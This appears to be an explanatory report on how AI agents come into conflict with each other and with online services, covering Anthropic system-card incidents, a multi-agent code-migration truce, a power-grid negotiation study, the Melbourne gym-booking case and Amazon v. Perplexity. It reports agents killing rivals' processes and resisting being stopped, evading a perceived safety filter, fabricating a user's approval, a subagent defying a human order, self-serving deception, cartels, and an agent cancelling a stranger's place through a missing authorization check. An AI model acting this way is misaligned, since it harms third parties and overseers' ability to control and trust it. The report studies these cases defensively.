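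Agents can come into conflict even when their instructions are compatible. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Mythos 5 describes a case from internal use. Several agents had to solve mathematics problems, and a software fault sometimes started them in the same folder, with shared files and a shared limit on requests. Many stopped the programs of the agents they shared resources with and tried to keep their own from being stopped. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was stopping them because of words in their reasoning, so they tried to avoid those words.

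No agent's answer to a mathematics problem prevented another agent from answering, so this was a coordination failure. Giving each agent a separate folder would have removed most of the cause. Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of the model found no other instance, so this one is evidence that such conflicts can happen by accident, but not that they are common.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), worries that more aggressive training could make agents over-eager, so that smaller and smaller mistakes lead to conflict, even between agents that are supposed to cooperate. An agent that has learned to get past every obstacle will tend to treat other agents as obstacles too.

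### What an agent should do when its work is undone

The runs that ended well suggest a procedure that an operator can put in an agent's instructions. Each step also needs something from the operator.

1. **Notice that the work is being undone.** The agent should compare the current state with what it last saved. The operator needs to provide a log that shows which account made each change, and each agent needs its own account.
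2. **Stop repeating the action.** The operator should set a limit on repeats and tell the agent that stopping with an explanation is an acceptable result. Otherwise, an agent with instructions to finish the job has a reason to keep going.
3. **Look for another party's purpose.** The agent should read the log, the notes attached to changes and any list of current tasks. The operator has to keep that list up to date, with the name of the person behind each task.
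4. **Make contact through a visible channel.** The agent should say what it has to do, for whom, and what it has already changed. The operator should provide a message board or ticket system that all the principals can read, since agents can use a private channel to make deals at their principals' expense.
5. **Leave the shared system working.** The agent should remove any measures it took against others and help restore a version that works. The operator needs to keep a backup and a test that shows whether the system is running properly.
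6. **Refer the choice to someone with authority over both instructions.** The operator has to name this person in advance, along with a deputy and a rule for what happens if neither answers.

A calculation can help set the limit in step 2. Suppose other work on the system accidentally overwrites an agent's changes about once every ten hours. The chance of two or more such accidents in one hour is 1 − e^(−0.1) × 1.1, or about 0.5 percent. A second reversal within an hour is therefore probably not an accident, and a third attempt will probably fail too. But the cause may still be an ordinary program that restores an old version on a schedule.

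In the migration experiment, the best version to restore would have been the original Python program, because it worked and keeping it for a few more hours would have favoured none of the three languages. If each agent had restored its own last version, the conflict would have continued.

This procedure can be unfair if only some agents follow it. If the Go agent stops and the Rust agent doesn't, the Rust version stays, and the Go agent's principal loses because their agent behaved well. The shared system therefore needs to block every agent from changing the disputed part until someone decides. This is one use for an automatic halt imposed from outside.

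A competitor's agent could also abuse the procedure by inventing a conflicting instruction to make others stop. The operator can reduce this risk by checking whether the claimed principal exists and freezing only the disputed part for a short time. Training agents to resist manipulation also has risks. According to Anderson, Claude models lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when it left that training out for Opus 4.8.

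The answer in step 6 has to come from a person, through a route that no agent can write to. A signed entry in the ticket system is safer than an agent's report of what somebody said. Anthropic's monitoring found that a subagent edited a running job although a human had forbidden it, and cited its supervisor agent's instruction as approval. Both agents had acknowledged the human's order. In another case, Mythos 5 made up a message from a user confirming a change to an experiment, then made the change. Such cases were rare, at less than 0.01 percent of the model outputs Anthropic monitored, but a dispute gives an agent an unusually strong reason to find approval where there is none.

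### Deciding between the instructions

An operator that can foresee the conflict can rank the instructions in advance. For example, the shop's owner could decide that the minimum price for kettles overrides price matching, so the pricing agent stops lowering the price at 90. A fixed priority takes no time to apply, and ordinary software can enforce it. However, the lower-ranked instruction may go completely unmet, even if relaxing the higher-ranked one slightly would have preserved most of its benefit.

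Giving priority to the latest instruction works well when one person has changed their mind. It doesn't work as a general rule, because two people who disagree can each repeat their instruction to make it the latest, which turns the agents' dispute into a dispute between their principals.

A priority also has to be enforceable. When Anthropic named one agent chief executive in its game-building experiment, it made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* argues that this was because the chief executive could not cancel other agents' work, manage budgets or refer unclear questions to a human. It also argues that an orchestrator with real control could have prevented the three-language dispute by allowing only one language from the start.

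Negotiation between the agents requires less foresight. The agents know the details of their tasks and may find a trade nobody had thought of. But a stubborn agent can get more than a reasonable one, and the agents may trade away things their principals never agreed to give up.

A neutral arbiter, which can be another agent or an ordinary program, makes stubbornness less of an advantage. It works best for questions of fact. In Anthropic's vulnerability search, for example, an arbiter agent decided whether security vulnerabilities were real. Whether a company should use Rust or Go depends on what the company wants, so an arbiter can't settle that fairly unless someone with authority has told it what to value.

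A human with authority over both instructions can change them, which no arbiter can do. This person may know that the Go request is out of date, or that the company has no Rust programmers to maintain the result. But asking a person takes time. Suppose a company runs 80 agents and each has one conflict a week with another agent. At five minutes per decision, the 40 conflicts would take someone 3 hours and 20 minutes a week. If the same conflict keeps coming back, the person can turn their decision into a fixed priority, so that the agents refer only new conflicts.

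When the principals work for different organisations, there may be nobody with authority over both. The owner of the shared system can decide what happens on it, but can't set either principal's goals. The agents should stop, and the principals have to negotiate with each other directly or say what their agents may concede.

### Negotiation and arbitration on a power grid

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiation with two kinds of arbitration on a simulated power grid. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to agree on how to use two diesel generators and two batteries during one evening hour. Grid electricity was expensive at that hour, so the agent that had to keep costs down wanted to run the generators at their full 0.6 megawatts and draw 0.34 megawatts from the batteries. The other agent had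 to keep reserves for emergencies, so it wanted to leave the generators off and charge the batteries at 0.34 megawatts.

The agents tried to reach agreement in three ways, with 20 trials of each. In one, they exchanged offers directly. In another, a mediator agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises. In the third, an ordinary program calculated the compromises by a fixed procedure, and its last compromise became the result if the agents had not agreed after ten rounds.

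The fixed procedure starts from the average of the two proposals. In later rounds, it takes a weighted average, where each agent's weight is

(distance from its first proposal to the last compromise) / (distance from its current proposal to the last compromise).

To see why the weights matter, suppose two agents disagree about a single number and first ask for 0 and 10. The program suggests 5. The first agent then moves to 4, while the second stays at 10. A plain average would now be 7, leaving the first agent worse off for conceding. But the first agent's weight is 5/1 = 5, and the second's is 5/5 = 1. The weighted average is (5 × 4 + 1 × 10)/6 = 5, so the first agent is no worse off for conceding.

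In this example, the compromise would stay at 5 even if both agents moved closer to it. The procedure can improve on the midpoint only when the agents bargain over several issues, because each can then concede most on the issues that matter least to it. This is roughly what happened on the grid. In all three arrangements, the cost agent gave up diesel power but insisted on using the batteries, and the results were usually close to no diesel and modest battery use.

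Poudel and colleagues scored each result from 0, the worst possible for an agent, to 1, the best possible:

| Method | Average score, cost agent | Average score, reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both agents did better than the midpoint with every method, though the mediator helped the cost agent very little. With direct negotiation, the agents usually reached results that neither could have improved for itself without making the other worse off, but these results varied the most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made results more consistent and fairer but less efficient.

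The averages support the claim about efficiency better than the claim about fairness. The mediator left the agents 0.12 apart on average, compared with 0.07 for the other two methods. Direct negotiation may still have been less fair in individual trials, because large gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average. But a mediator that consistently favours one side is unfair, and an operator should check an arbiter for such bias before relying on it.

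Poudel and colleagues also followed one randomly chosen trial of each method. Direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. Under the fixed procedure, the reserve agent became steadily less flexible and refused to let the batteries discharge, so after ten rounds the program imposed its own compromise. One trial of each method isn't enough to tell which is usually faster, but the fixed-procedure trial shows why a procedure needs a default result.

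The grid differs from the three-language dispute in two ways. A battery can run at a third of its power, while a program that is one-third Rust satisfies none of the three principals. The grid agents also had permission to compromise. They were told to seek agreement and could choose how far to move, and the cost agent was given limits on what it should accept. The cost agent was also warned that it would not be considered in future if there was no agreement after ten rounds. The agents in Anthropic's experiment had each been told only to move the program to a particular language.

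### Will more capable models settle these conflicts themselves?

Mythos 5 ended about 118 of its 120 runs in a truce, while most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or without a resolution. This difference is too large to be due to chance, and it is evidence that newer models will more often reach a truce when given incompatible instructions. The newer models also settled their conflicts sooner.

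However, a run counts as a truce even if one agent shut out the others, then restored their access and apologised. Anthropic reports that its Mythos models often succeeded in locking out other agents before they resolved the conflict productively, and warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. The share of runs that were peaceful throughout must therefore be lower than the 98 percent that ended in a truce. On a live system, even a brief lockout could interrupt work that customers depend on. An operator can prevent most lockouts by not giving the agents administrator rights, whichever model they use.

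The newer models also had different training from the older ones, which may have made them more considerate as well as more skilled. The trend might therefore not continue in a more skilled model with different training.

All the models were Claude models, and other families may be more aggressive, as the GPT and Qwen agents were in Paliskara and colleagues' token-budget test. A truce requires every agent's agreement, so the least willing agent limits how often a mixed group can reach one. For example, if one of three agents would agree in only 30 percent of runs, the group can reach a truce in at most 30 percent.

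Identical copies may also find it easier to agree, because each agent proposes solutions to two others that reason in much the same way. But the similarity could make things worse if all three choose to attack at the same moment. Anthropic's results don't separate these effects, because no run mixed different models.

### May agents bargain away their instructions?

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament, comparing how well the application performed in each language and agreeing to keep the winner. The Rust agent expected Rust to win. In its private reasoning, it called the proposal self-serving but principled, and reminded itself not to appear to pick measures that favored it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the program and gave up on what their principals had asked for.

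Judged only by its outcome, the truce was as good as any other result. Only one language could be chosen, so two principals were going to be disappointed anyway, and no other result would have been better for one principal without being worse for another. The fighting stopped, and the company got a working program and some useful measurements.

The agents had no authority to choose the programming language. A principal might want Go because the company's programmers know it, which a speed test doesn't measure. The agent with the most to gain from the test proposed it, and the principals had no say. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, and that someone outside the group of agents should judge whether the result is what the users wanted.

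An agent that drops its principal's instruction because its peers have agreed on something else may be pleasant to work with in a dispute over programming languages, but the same tendency could also lead it to join in something harmful. Anderson reports that some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face this year reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator helped make them defer to other agents.

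An agent that stops and reports the conflict leaves the choice open, so its principal can still insist on Go, whereas an agent that concedes has already made the choice. Agents can safely agree on whatever their instructions don't specify, such as who works first or which folder each one uses. They could also run the tournament, as long as they treat the result as information for the person who decides.

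A principal can also authorise an agent to give something up, as the grid agents' principals did in their instructions. The principal should specify what the agent may give up, how much, and whom it has to tell. For example, the owner of the kitchenware shop could let the pricing agent charge up to 5 more than the cheapest competitor when another instruction requires it. If that competitor charged 85, the two agents could settle on 90 and keep the kettle on sale. If the competitor dropped to 80, they would have to ask the owner.

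## Sending agents to online services that did not expect them

Agents that work for one company usually have an owner or manager who can settle their disputes. On a public website, the people an agent affects may have no agent of their own, and the website's owner may never have thought about agents. In April 2026, an agent in Melbourne cancelled a stranger's place on a gym's waiting list while trying to get its user into a class.

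### The gym booking

The user, Andrew Bird, described the incident in a blog post, which he has since deleted without explaining why. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported the case on 10 August, and most other outlets retold ABC's story. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a repost of a BBC report, draws on both Bird's post and ABC's story. Bird was using OpenClaw, a program that lets people message a language model through apps such as WhatsApp and have it carry out tasks. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and Bird had already used it to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants.

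Bird asked the agent to book his gym classes, and it found a way to reserve them further ahead than the gym allowed. He was also fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, so he asked whether it could move him up. The agent discovered that the booking software's API, the set of commands that other programs can send to it, let any user cancel anyone's place. It cancelled the place of the first person on the list and told Bird that he had moved from fourth to third.

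Bird asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't put the stranger back on the waiting list. PhoneArena explains that the software checked for authority when someone made a reservation or joined the waiting list, but not when they cancelled. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, the agent apologised and told Bird that the person would have to rejoin the list themselves. At Bird's request, it then wrote to the software's provider to report the flaw.

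The accounts differ on some details. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says the agent booked classes months ahead, while PBS says several weeks. The discrepancy may come from ABC's report, where a reader of security expert Bruce Schneier's blog found both versions. It is also unclear whether the agent made these early bookings or only offered to. In the ABC passage that Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI Genie in the Wild*, the agent reports that it had "discovered a way" to make them. Bird's own post reportedly left out some details that ABC later included.

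One person lost a place on the waiting list, and Bird still had two people ahead of him, but several outlets overstated the harm. The headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* (2026) and the title of an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents both call the waiting-list place a reservation. Tom's Hardware wrote that the agent had thrown a participant out of the class, and PhoneArena wrote that it had started cancelling several people's reservations. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, whereas the BBC reports that it is not considered a serious cyber-attack.

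The evidence for this is Bird's account and his chat with the agent. Engadget reports that neither Anthropic nor the software's developer responded to requests for comment. Information Age reports that many people were sceptical because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. It also quotes OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, as saying that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such actions. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often agents behave like this. But missing authority checks are a familiar flaw in online services, and an agent with access to an API can easily find one.

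### A missing check is not permission

Two things had to go wrong for the stranger to lose their place. The booking software didn't check whether the user cancelling a place was the one who held it, and the agent treated the lack of a check as permission.

The agent described the cancellation as a test. It had found that the software might let it cancel other people's places, and it tried this on a real person. Even if the software allowed the cancellation, that did not give the agent permission to make it. The agent already knew enough to answer Bird's question by telling him that the only way up the list was to cancel somebody else's place, and that it shouldn't do that.

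Bird's request was ambiguous, since he asked whether something was possible and the agent did it. But clearer wording is not a practical remedy, because users are unlikely to think of every restriction they would need to state. Engadget asks whether Bird was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything". The operator can put the general rule in the agent's instructions once, so that users don't have to foresee each way the agent might break it.

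Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor at the Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the case was a textbook alignment failure, but that the real risk is the fragile infrastructure agents exploit. Schneier likewise expects AIs to find and exploit any vulnerability, and wants defences to improve quickly. They are right that a check in the booking software would have stopped this agent and any other agent or person who tried the same thing. But it would have protected only the gyms that use this software. A well-behaved agent would have left the list alone at every service it visited, including those that never fix their flaws. Neither the operator nor the gym can rely on the other, so both need to take precautions.

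The day after ABC's report, the Australian government's cyber-security agency advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a human review what the agents do, particularly where they interact with other people or outside services (ASD, 2026). But booking a pilates class would have seemed low-risk to Bird because he had little to lose, and the risk was to someone else. Human review isn't always enough either. Bird could approve spending his own money, but he had no authority to give up a stranger's place, so the agent should not have cancelled it even with his approval.

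### How much traffic is automated

Agents can also harm a service without breaking into it, by making too many requests. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Cloudflare's count, bots overtook humans in June and made 57.5 percent of web page requests. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had not expected this until 2027, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*.

The figure covers every kind of bot, including search engines' crawlers and programs unrelated to AI. It counts only requests for HTML, the text files that make up web pages. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* points out that this leaves out video streaming, mobile apps, games and email. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also uses Cloudflare's data, but puts bots at 35.2 percent of all web traffic in June.

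Both figures can be right, because a person's browser requests a page and then its pictures, fonts and scripts, while a bot may request only the text. If the two figures describe the same traffic, people's browsers make about 2.5 times as many requests per page as bots do.

Neither figure measures human attention. Suppose someone asks an assistant to find a good kettle. The assistant opens 30 product pages and recommends three, which the user then reads. Automated requests make up 30 of the 33 page requests, or 91 percent, but all 33 were for one customer, who read three pages.

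Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against bots, which benefit if bots seem widespread. Thales, another such company, puts bots at 53 percent of traffic in 2026 and says they overtook humans in 2023, three years earlier than Cloudflare does. Fortune attributes such discrepancies to the lack of a standard measure, since no company can see the whole web. Cloudflare sees only the websites that use its network, and some of them presumably joined because they already had trouble with bots. Any count of bots also depends on guesses about which visitors are human, so it may miss bots that imitate browsers well and include people with unusual privacy settings.

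A website's own logs are more useful to its operator than any of these percentages. They show how many requests the server handles in its busiest minute, which pages are slow to produce, and which visitors keep requesting those pages.

### Crawlers and agents acting for a user

Automated traffic can take a website offline, as happened to The Numbers, a site with data about films. But the owner can't tell from a crash alone whether the visitors were crawlers collecting training data or agents acting for users, and the two require different remedies.

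A training crawler collects as many pages as it can, whether or not anyone has asked about them. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, most AI crawling is of this kind and sends almost no visitors back. TechnologyChecker calculates that Anthropic read about 4,580 pages for every visitor it referred in the four weeks to 22 June, but 988 over the third quarter. Because this ratio can fall by more than three-quarters so quickly, it is a poor basis for a lasting policy.

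An agent acting for a user visits a service because the user wants something now. HotHardware's *AI Bots Are Now Dominating Internet Traffic Over Humans* lists comparing flights, tracking prices and ordering food among these agents' tasks. Fetches triggered by users' questions are still the smaller part of AI traffic, but they grew quickly in 2025. An agent may also log in and change things, which a crawler has no reason to do.

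A crawler's work is usually not urgent, so it can request pages slowly enough to avoid overloading a server. Suppose the kitchenware shop has 5,000 pages, its server can produce 20 pages a second, and customers request 5 a second at busy times. A crawler that requests 50 pages a second overloads the server, and customers get slow pages or errors for at least five and a half minutes. If the same crawler requests one page a second, it finishes in 83 minutes and customers don't notice.

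Slowing down each agent helps less when many users send agents at once. If the shop emails its customers about a sale and 300 of their assistants each open ten pages, the server needs two and a half minutes to answer the 3,000 requests, even though none of the assistants has done anything unreasonable. The shop can prepare by storing finished copies of the sale pages, so the server doesn't have to produce them again for every visitor.

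### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Website owners have used a file called robots.txt since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. A crawler fetches this file before it visits anything else. The kitchenware shop's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /basket/
Disallow: /search

User-agent: ExampleTrainingBot
Disallow: /
```

In the first group, the site operator asks all crawlers to stay away from shopping baskets and search results, which take a lot of computing to produce and are useless in a search engine. In the second, the operator asks one named crawler to stay away from the whole site. A crawler follows the group that names it and uses the general group only if none does. Under the standard, crawlers may visit everything if the file doesn't exist, but they must treat the whole site as off limits if a server error prevents them from reading it.

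A robots.txt file can reduce load from well-behaved crawlers with almost no effort, but it can't enforce its rules. It can't protect private pages either, and listing them there reveals their addresses to anyone who reads the file. The standard has no rule for how fast a crawler may go, although some sites add a line for this that some crawlers follow. It also doesn't cover what a logged-in user may do, so a robots.txt file would not have prevented the stranger from losing their place at the gym.

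People disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent that opens a page because its user asked for it. Some argue that the agent is more like a browser than a crawler, and browsers ignore the file. But an agent can open 30 pages in the time a person takes to open one, and preventing that sort of load is one of the file's main purposes. An agent should probably follow the file whenever it chooses the pages itself. If its user names a single page that the file excludes, the agent can tell the user and let them open it themselves.

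### What a visiting agent should do

The operator of a visiting agent usually can't change the service or consult its owner in advance, but can control how the agent behaves. The operator should enforce as much of the following as possible in the software that sends the agent's requests, because a model may stop following an instruction partway through a long task.

1. Use the interface that the service documents for outside programs, or the ordinary pages if there isn't one. A command that the agent discovers by inspecting the service's code may work, but the owner hasn't offered it to visitors.
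2. Identify the agent. Every web request has a field for the name of the program that sends it, where the operator can put the agent's name and a contact address. Anyone can copy a name, so this helps honest parties find each other but proves nothing without a cryptographic signature.
3. Follow robots.txt and any refusals. A busy service can answer with the code 429, which means "too many requests", and can include the number of seconds to wait. The agent's software should wait that long before trying again, or use back-off with random delays if the service gives no number. It shouldn't continue from another address or hand the task to a fresh agent.
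4. Limit parallel requests to each service, counting all the operator's agents together. If an assistant has 10,000 users and each user's agent may open two connections, a small shop could face 20,000. The operator can also fetch a public page once and share the copy among its agents, as long as nobody needs a newer one.
5. Never experiment on other people's records. If the agent comes across a command that seems to affect them, it should leave the command alone and report the flaw to its user and the service's owner.
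6. Ask the user before doing anything irreversible. The agent should look for the opposite action before it acts, and treat the action as irreversible if it finds none.

The early bookings at the gym show why a rule about other people's records isn't enough. If the agent did make them, it changed only Bird's own bookings, but it took places that other members could not yet reserve. An agent also has to follow limits it knows about, even if the software doesn't enforce them.

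Asking about everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent, and a user who gets 40 questions will soon approve them without reading. It makes sense to reserve questions for payments, cancellations, messages to other people and anything the user has to sign. The question should include the exact consequence. Asking Bird "Shall I cancel another member's place?" would have alerted him to the problem, which "Shall I move you up the list?" would not have done.

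### What a service should do

A service can't rely on visiting agents to follow any of this, so it needs its own protections. The most urgent is to check authority on every call. When the server receives a request to cancel a place, it should look up who sent the request and who holds the place, and refuse unless the sender is the holder or a member of staff. Hiding the cancel button from other users isn't enough, because an agent can send the command without the button. The server also has to enforce rules such as how far ahead a member may book.

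ASD recommends scanning software for vulnerabilities and using appropriate authentication, which means checking who a user is. Authentication would not have been enough at the gym if the agent was logged in as Bird, because the software would have identified him correctly and still let the agent cancel someone else's place. A developer can find this flaw by creating two test accounts and having each one try every command on the other's records, which should fail every time.

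Few gyms write their own booking software, so most would depend on their provider to run this test. A single fix by the provider can then protect every gym that uses the software. People who build their own systems are worse off. A reader of Schneier's blog describes a friend with no software background who is building a website to rent out a holiday home. The reader expects many such sites to miss their security updates.

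#### Limits per principal

Many services limit how many requests may come from one internet address or connection. This is easy to set up, but it penalises people who share an address and does little to stop anyone who has several. Suppose an online shop allows 60 requests a minute from each address. If 300 students use the shop through their university's single address, each can make one request every five minutes, while someone who rents 50 addresses can make 3,000 a minute.

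A limit per principal avoids both problems. The service can set the limit for each customer's account and tie accounts to something harder to get many of than an email address, such as a gym membership or a payment card. Visitors who haven't logged in are still a problem because the service doesn't know who they are. It can let them read stored copies of pages under a loose limit per IP address and require an account for requests that take a lot of computing.

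#### Request keys for repeated orders

An agent that gets no reply to an order can't tell whether the order failed or the reply was lost. If it orders again, it may buy the same thing twice. A *request key*, which programmers call an idempotency key, prevents this. It is a unique code that the agent's software attaches to a purchase and sends again with every retry.

Suppose an agent orders one kettle for 100, and the connection fails just after the shop has accepted the order:

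| What happens | Without a request key | With a request key |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the order | The shop creates order 5012 and charges 100 | The shop creates order 5012, charges 100 and stores the key with the result |
| The connection fails | The agent gets no answer | The agent gets no answer |
| The agent sends the order again | The shop creates order 5013 and charges another 100 | The shop finds the key and returns the details of order 5012 |
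| Result | Two kettles, 200 charged | One kettle, 100 charged |

If the shop receives 10,000 such orders a month, loses the answer to one in 200, and each agent that gets no answer retries once, it sends out about 50 unwanted kettles and has to refund about 5,000.

As with version numbers, the shop must check the key, store it and create the order in one indivisible step. It should refuse a request that reuses a key for a different order, since that is probably a mistake. It also needs to keep each key for longer than any agent is likely to keep retrying. If a separate company takes the payment, the shop should send that company a key too, because the connection between them can fail in the same way.

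A conventional program repeats a failed request exactly, but a language-model agent that gets an error may plan the purchase again and call its shopping tool as if for the first time. If the tool creates a new idempotency key for each call, the shop will treat the second call as a new order. The tool should therefore create the key when the user approves the purchase, save it before sending anything, and use it until the purchase succeeds or the user cancels it.

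If a shop doesn't accept request keys, the agent can check its order history before trying again. This usually works, but an order the shop is still processing may not appear there yet.

#### Holds and an interface for agents

An agent that asks its user before paying for a booking needs the service to hold the place while the user decides. The hold should expire, but its length should depend on how quickly people answer. If it lasts five minutes and the user is in a half-hour meeting, the agent loses the place because it correctly asked first. A gym could hold a place for an hour if the class is next week and for ten minutes if it is this evening. It should also allow each member only one hold per class and refuse immediate renewals, or an agent could keep a place indefinitely without paying.

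Agents cause less trouble when a service gives them an interface of their own. The kitchenware shop could offer its prices and stock as a plain list, which an agent can fetch in one request instead of thousands. A gym could offer to notify agents when a place becomes free, so that they don't have to keep checking. The owner can also decide which commands to include, which gives agents less reason to look for others. A small business may not be able to afford to build an interface, but its software provider can build one for all its customers.

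### What strict blocking costs

A service can also try to keep out all automated visitors with puzzles, lists of blocked addresses or software that detects unusual behaviour. These filters also block some people. Suppose the kitchenware shop gets 1,000 human visits a day, 3 percent of them lead to a purchase, and the average profit per purchase is 20. A filter that wrongly blocks 2 percent of human visits costs the shop 12 a day, or about 4,400 a year. If a bigger server could handle the automated traffic for 1,200 a year, the server would be the better choice. But if bots would take the shop offline for one day a month without a filter, the shop would lose 7,200 a year, so the filter would be worth having despite the lost sales.

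These errors affect some people more than the average suggests. Visual puzzles are hardest for people with poor eyesight, some of whom may be using an assistant because ordinary websites are difficult for them. Blocking whole countries is even less precise. HotHardware reports that bots make 76.2 percent of requests from Singapore, so if a shop blocked the country, nearly one in four of the blocked requests would come from people.

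A shop that blocks assistants also turns away customers, since a user whose assistant is blocked may well buy from a shop that allows it. A site funded by advertising has more reason to block them, because when an assistant summarises a page for its user, the site may pay to serve the page without anyone seeing the advertisements.

Strict blocking also gives operators a reason to disguise their agents. If a service rejects every agent that identifies itself, operators who want access will make their agents look like ordinary browsers, and the service will lose the information it needs to treat them sensibly. Amazon has sued Perplexity, an AI company, over a shopping agent that allegedly posed as an ordinary browser. A service can weaken this incentive by offering benefits, such as a higher request limit, to agents that identify themselves. It can also be strict about who may change a booking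 or place an order while letting almost anyone read its public pages at a reasonable speed.

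## Who is legally responsible for what an agent does on someone else's service

A customer might let an agent shop through their Amazon account even though Amazon forbids it. Another company supplies the agent and runs the model that decides what to click. If the visit is unlawful, either the customer or the supplier may have broken the law. A US federal appeals court first considered which of them is responsible in August 2026, in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity. The court found that Perplexity probably hadn't broken anti-hacking laws, but left most other questions open.

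### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to name the Assistant in its web requests, a step that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that Amazon also tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, but neither worked.

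Amazon sued in November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking from 1986, and on a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal law, but victims can also sue under it. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* sets out, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

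- intentionally accessed a computer;
- did so without authorisation, or went beyond what it was authorised to do;
- obtained information that way;
- obtained it from a "protected" computer, which includes almost any computer on the internet;
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. She found the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the ruling as an extension of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that let a platform block another company's access even though users had consented.

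Perplexity had asked for a $1 billion bond, which would have covered its losses if the injunction turned out to be wrong. Chesney refused because she had too little information to estimate those losses, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*. Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states. The court paused the injunction on the day it was due to take effect, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

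On 4 August, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless". According to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026), the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

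The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. This means only that those claims could succeed if the facts are as Amazon alleges.

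### Why the court decided that the user accessed Amazon

The Ninth Circuit first worked out which computers communicate with each other when someone shops with the Assistant:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
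4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the court took to mean a person or a company. That excludes the Assistant, which is "a tool, not a person", but could include Perplexity. However, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers communicate only with the user's computer. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

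The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users who help Perplexity gain access. The California law defines access more broadly, but the court thought it also concerned whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, and again decided this was the user.

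If the Assistant is a tool, it could still be either the user's or Perplexity's. The user decided to buy a kettle, but Perplexity's servers determined every click, and Amazon argued that this made the Assistant's actions Perplexity's own. The court's answer depends mostly on the route the messages took.

In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands the facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman suggests that a supplier becomes legally responsible once it helps its users enough, but that nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

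### An agent that runs on the supplier's servers

Suppose a user types "buy me a kettle" into a phone app, and the app's supplier opens a browser in its own data centre. The supplier's computer logs in to Amazon with the user's saved password, finds a kettle and pays. The user has made the same request, and Amazon receives the same order.

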